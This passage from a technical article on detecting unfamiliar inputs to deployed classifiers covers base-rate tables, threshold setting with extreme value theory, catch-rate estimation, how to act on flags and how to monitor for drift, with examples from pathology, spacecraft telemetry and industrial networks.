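A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. To estimate how many more, we can assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. If we set the distance between their means to match the FPR95 of 54.7%, we get an AUROC of 86.0%. This is close to the 86.3% that Huang and colleagues measured, so the assumption is reasonable for a rough calculation.

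| Familiar inputs flagged | False alarms | Unfamiliar caught | Unfamiliar missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 453 | 547 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 212 | 788 | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 59 | 941 | 5.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 14 | 986 | 12% |

At a rate of 0.1%, the workload is manageable, but the detector misses 94% of unfamiliar inputs, and a tail model can't change that. The figures in the last two rows depend heavily on the tails of the two distributions, which FPR95 and AUROC hardly constrain.

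### Setting up and maintaining a detector

If the classifier's interface returns only probabilities, entropy is a sensible first choice of score when there are many classes. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is equivalent to entropy. An operator who also has the features and training data should compare these scores with a feature distance, especially for medical images.

The threshold should come from recent held-out inputs from the same cameras, scanners or microphones that the classifier uses in deployment. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* lists dependent data and very small samples among the limits of extreme value theory, so many images of one patient should not count as independent inputs. Before fitting a tail, someone should check whether any of the highest-scoring inputs are mislabelled or broken, which takes an afternoon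 at most for 200 excesses.

Some applications fit a tail model where counting scores would be enough. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a GPD to the top 2% of scores, with at least 30 excesses, to set a threshold that 1% of scores should exceed. About half of the scores used in the fit lie above that threshold, so an empirical quantile would probably work nearly as well. The study rightly describes the 1% as a target, not a guaranteed false-positive rate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) compares its GPD threshold with the empirical quantile at rates of 1% and 0.1%, but not at rates too small to estimate by counting.

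To estimate the catch rate, the operator needs unfamiliar inputs that could plausibly arrive, such as slides of other cancers for a lung cancer classifier, rather than images chosen because they are easy to download. Small tests give rough estimates. If a detector catches 45 of 100 unfamiliar inputs, the true catch rate could easily be from 35% to 55%. The operator should not estimate the catch rate on the same inputs used to choose between scores.

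The operator then has to decide what happens when an input is flagged. A pathology system can pass the slide to a pathologist, and a voice assistant can ask the user to rephrase. Both responses take little effort, so the threshold can be fairly loose. Stopping a production line or blocking a customer's network connection is more disruptive. A flag does no good if nobody has time to check it, so the number of cases staff can handle each day sets a practical limit on the false-alarm rate.

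Operators may want to raise the threshold in situations that cause many false alarms. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026), a study of industrial network traffic, derives candidate thresholds for such a situation from past false alarms and correctly detected attacks. Because a higher threshold can also remove correct alarms, the study tests the candidates on both harmless data and data with attacks.

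Drift usually shows up first as a change in the number of flags. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100,000 familiar inputs a day should produce about 100 flags, and if the inputs are independent, the count should rarely fall outside 80 to 120. A jump to 200 could mean that the familiar inputs have changed or that unfamiliar ones are arriving. The count alone can't distinguish these, so a person has to look at some of the flagged inputs before anyone refits the threshold. Automatic threshold updates need the same check. The spacecraft system limits changes in its threshold to 5% per window, which prevents sudden jumps, but the threshold could still double in about 15 windows.

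Missed inputs are much harder to monitor. In the base-rate example, 547 of the nearly 950,000 inputs that the detector accepts are unfamiliar. A reviewer who checked 1,000 accepted inputs at random would find 0.6 unfamiliar ones on average, and most likely none. Checking the accepted inputs with scores just below the threshold should find more, but not those the classifier labels with near certainty.
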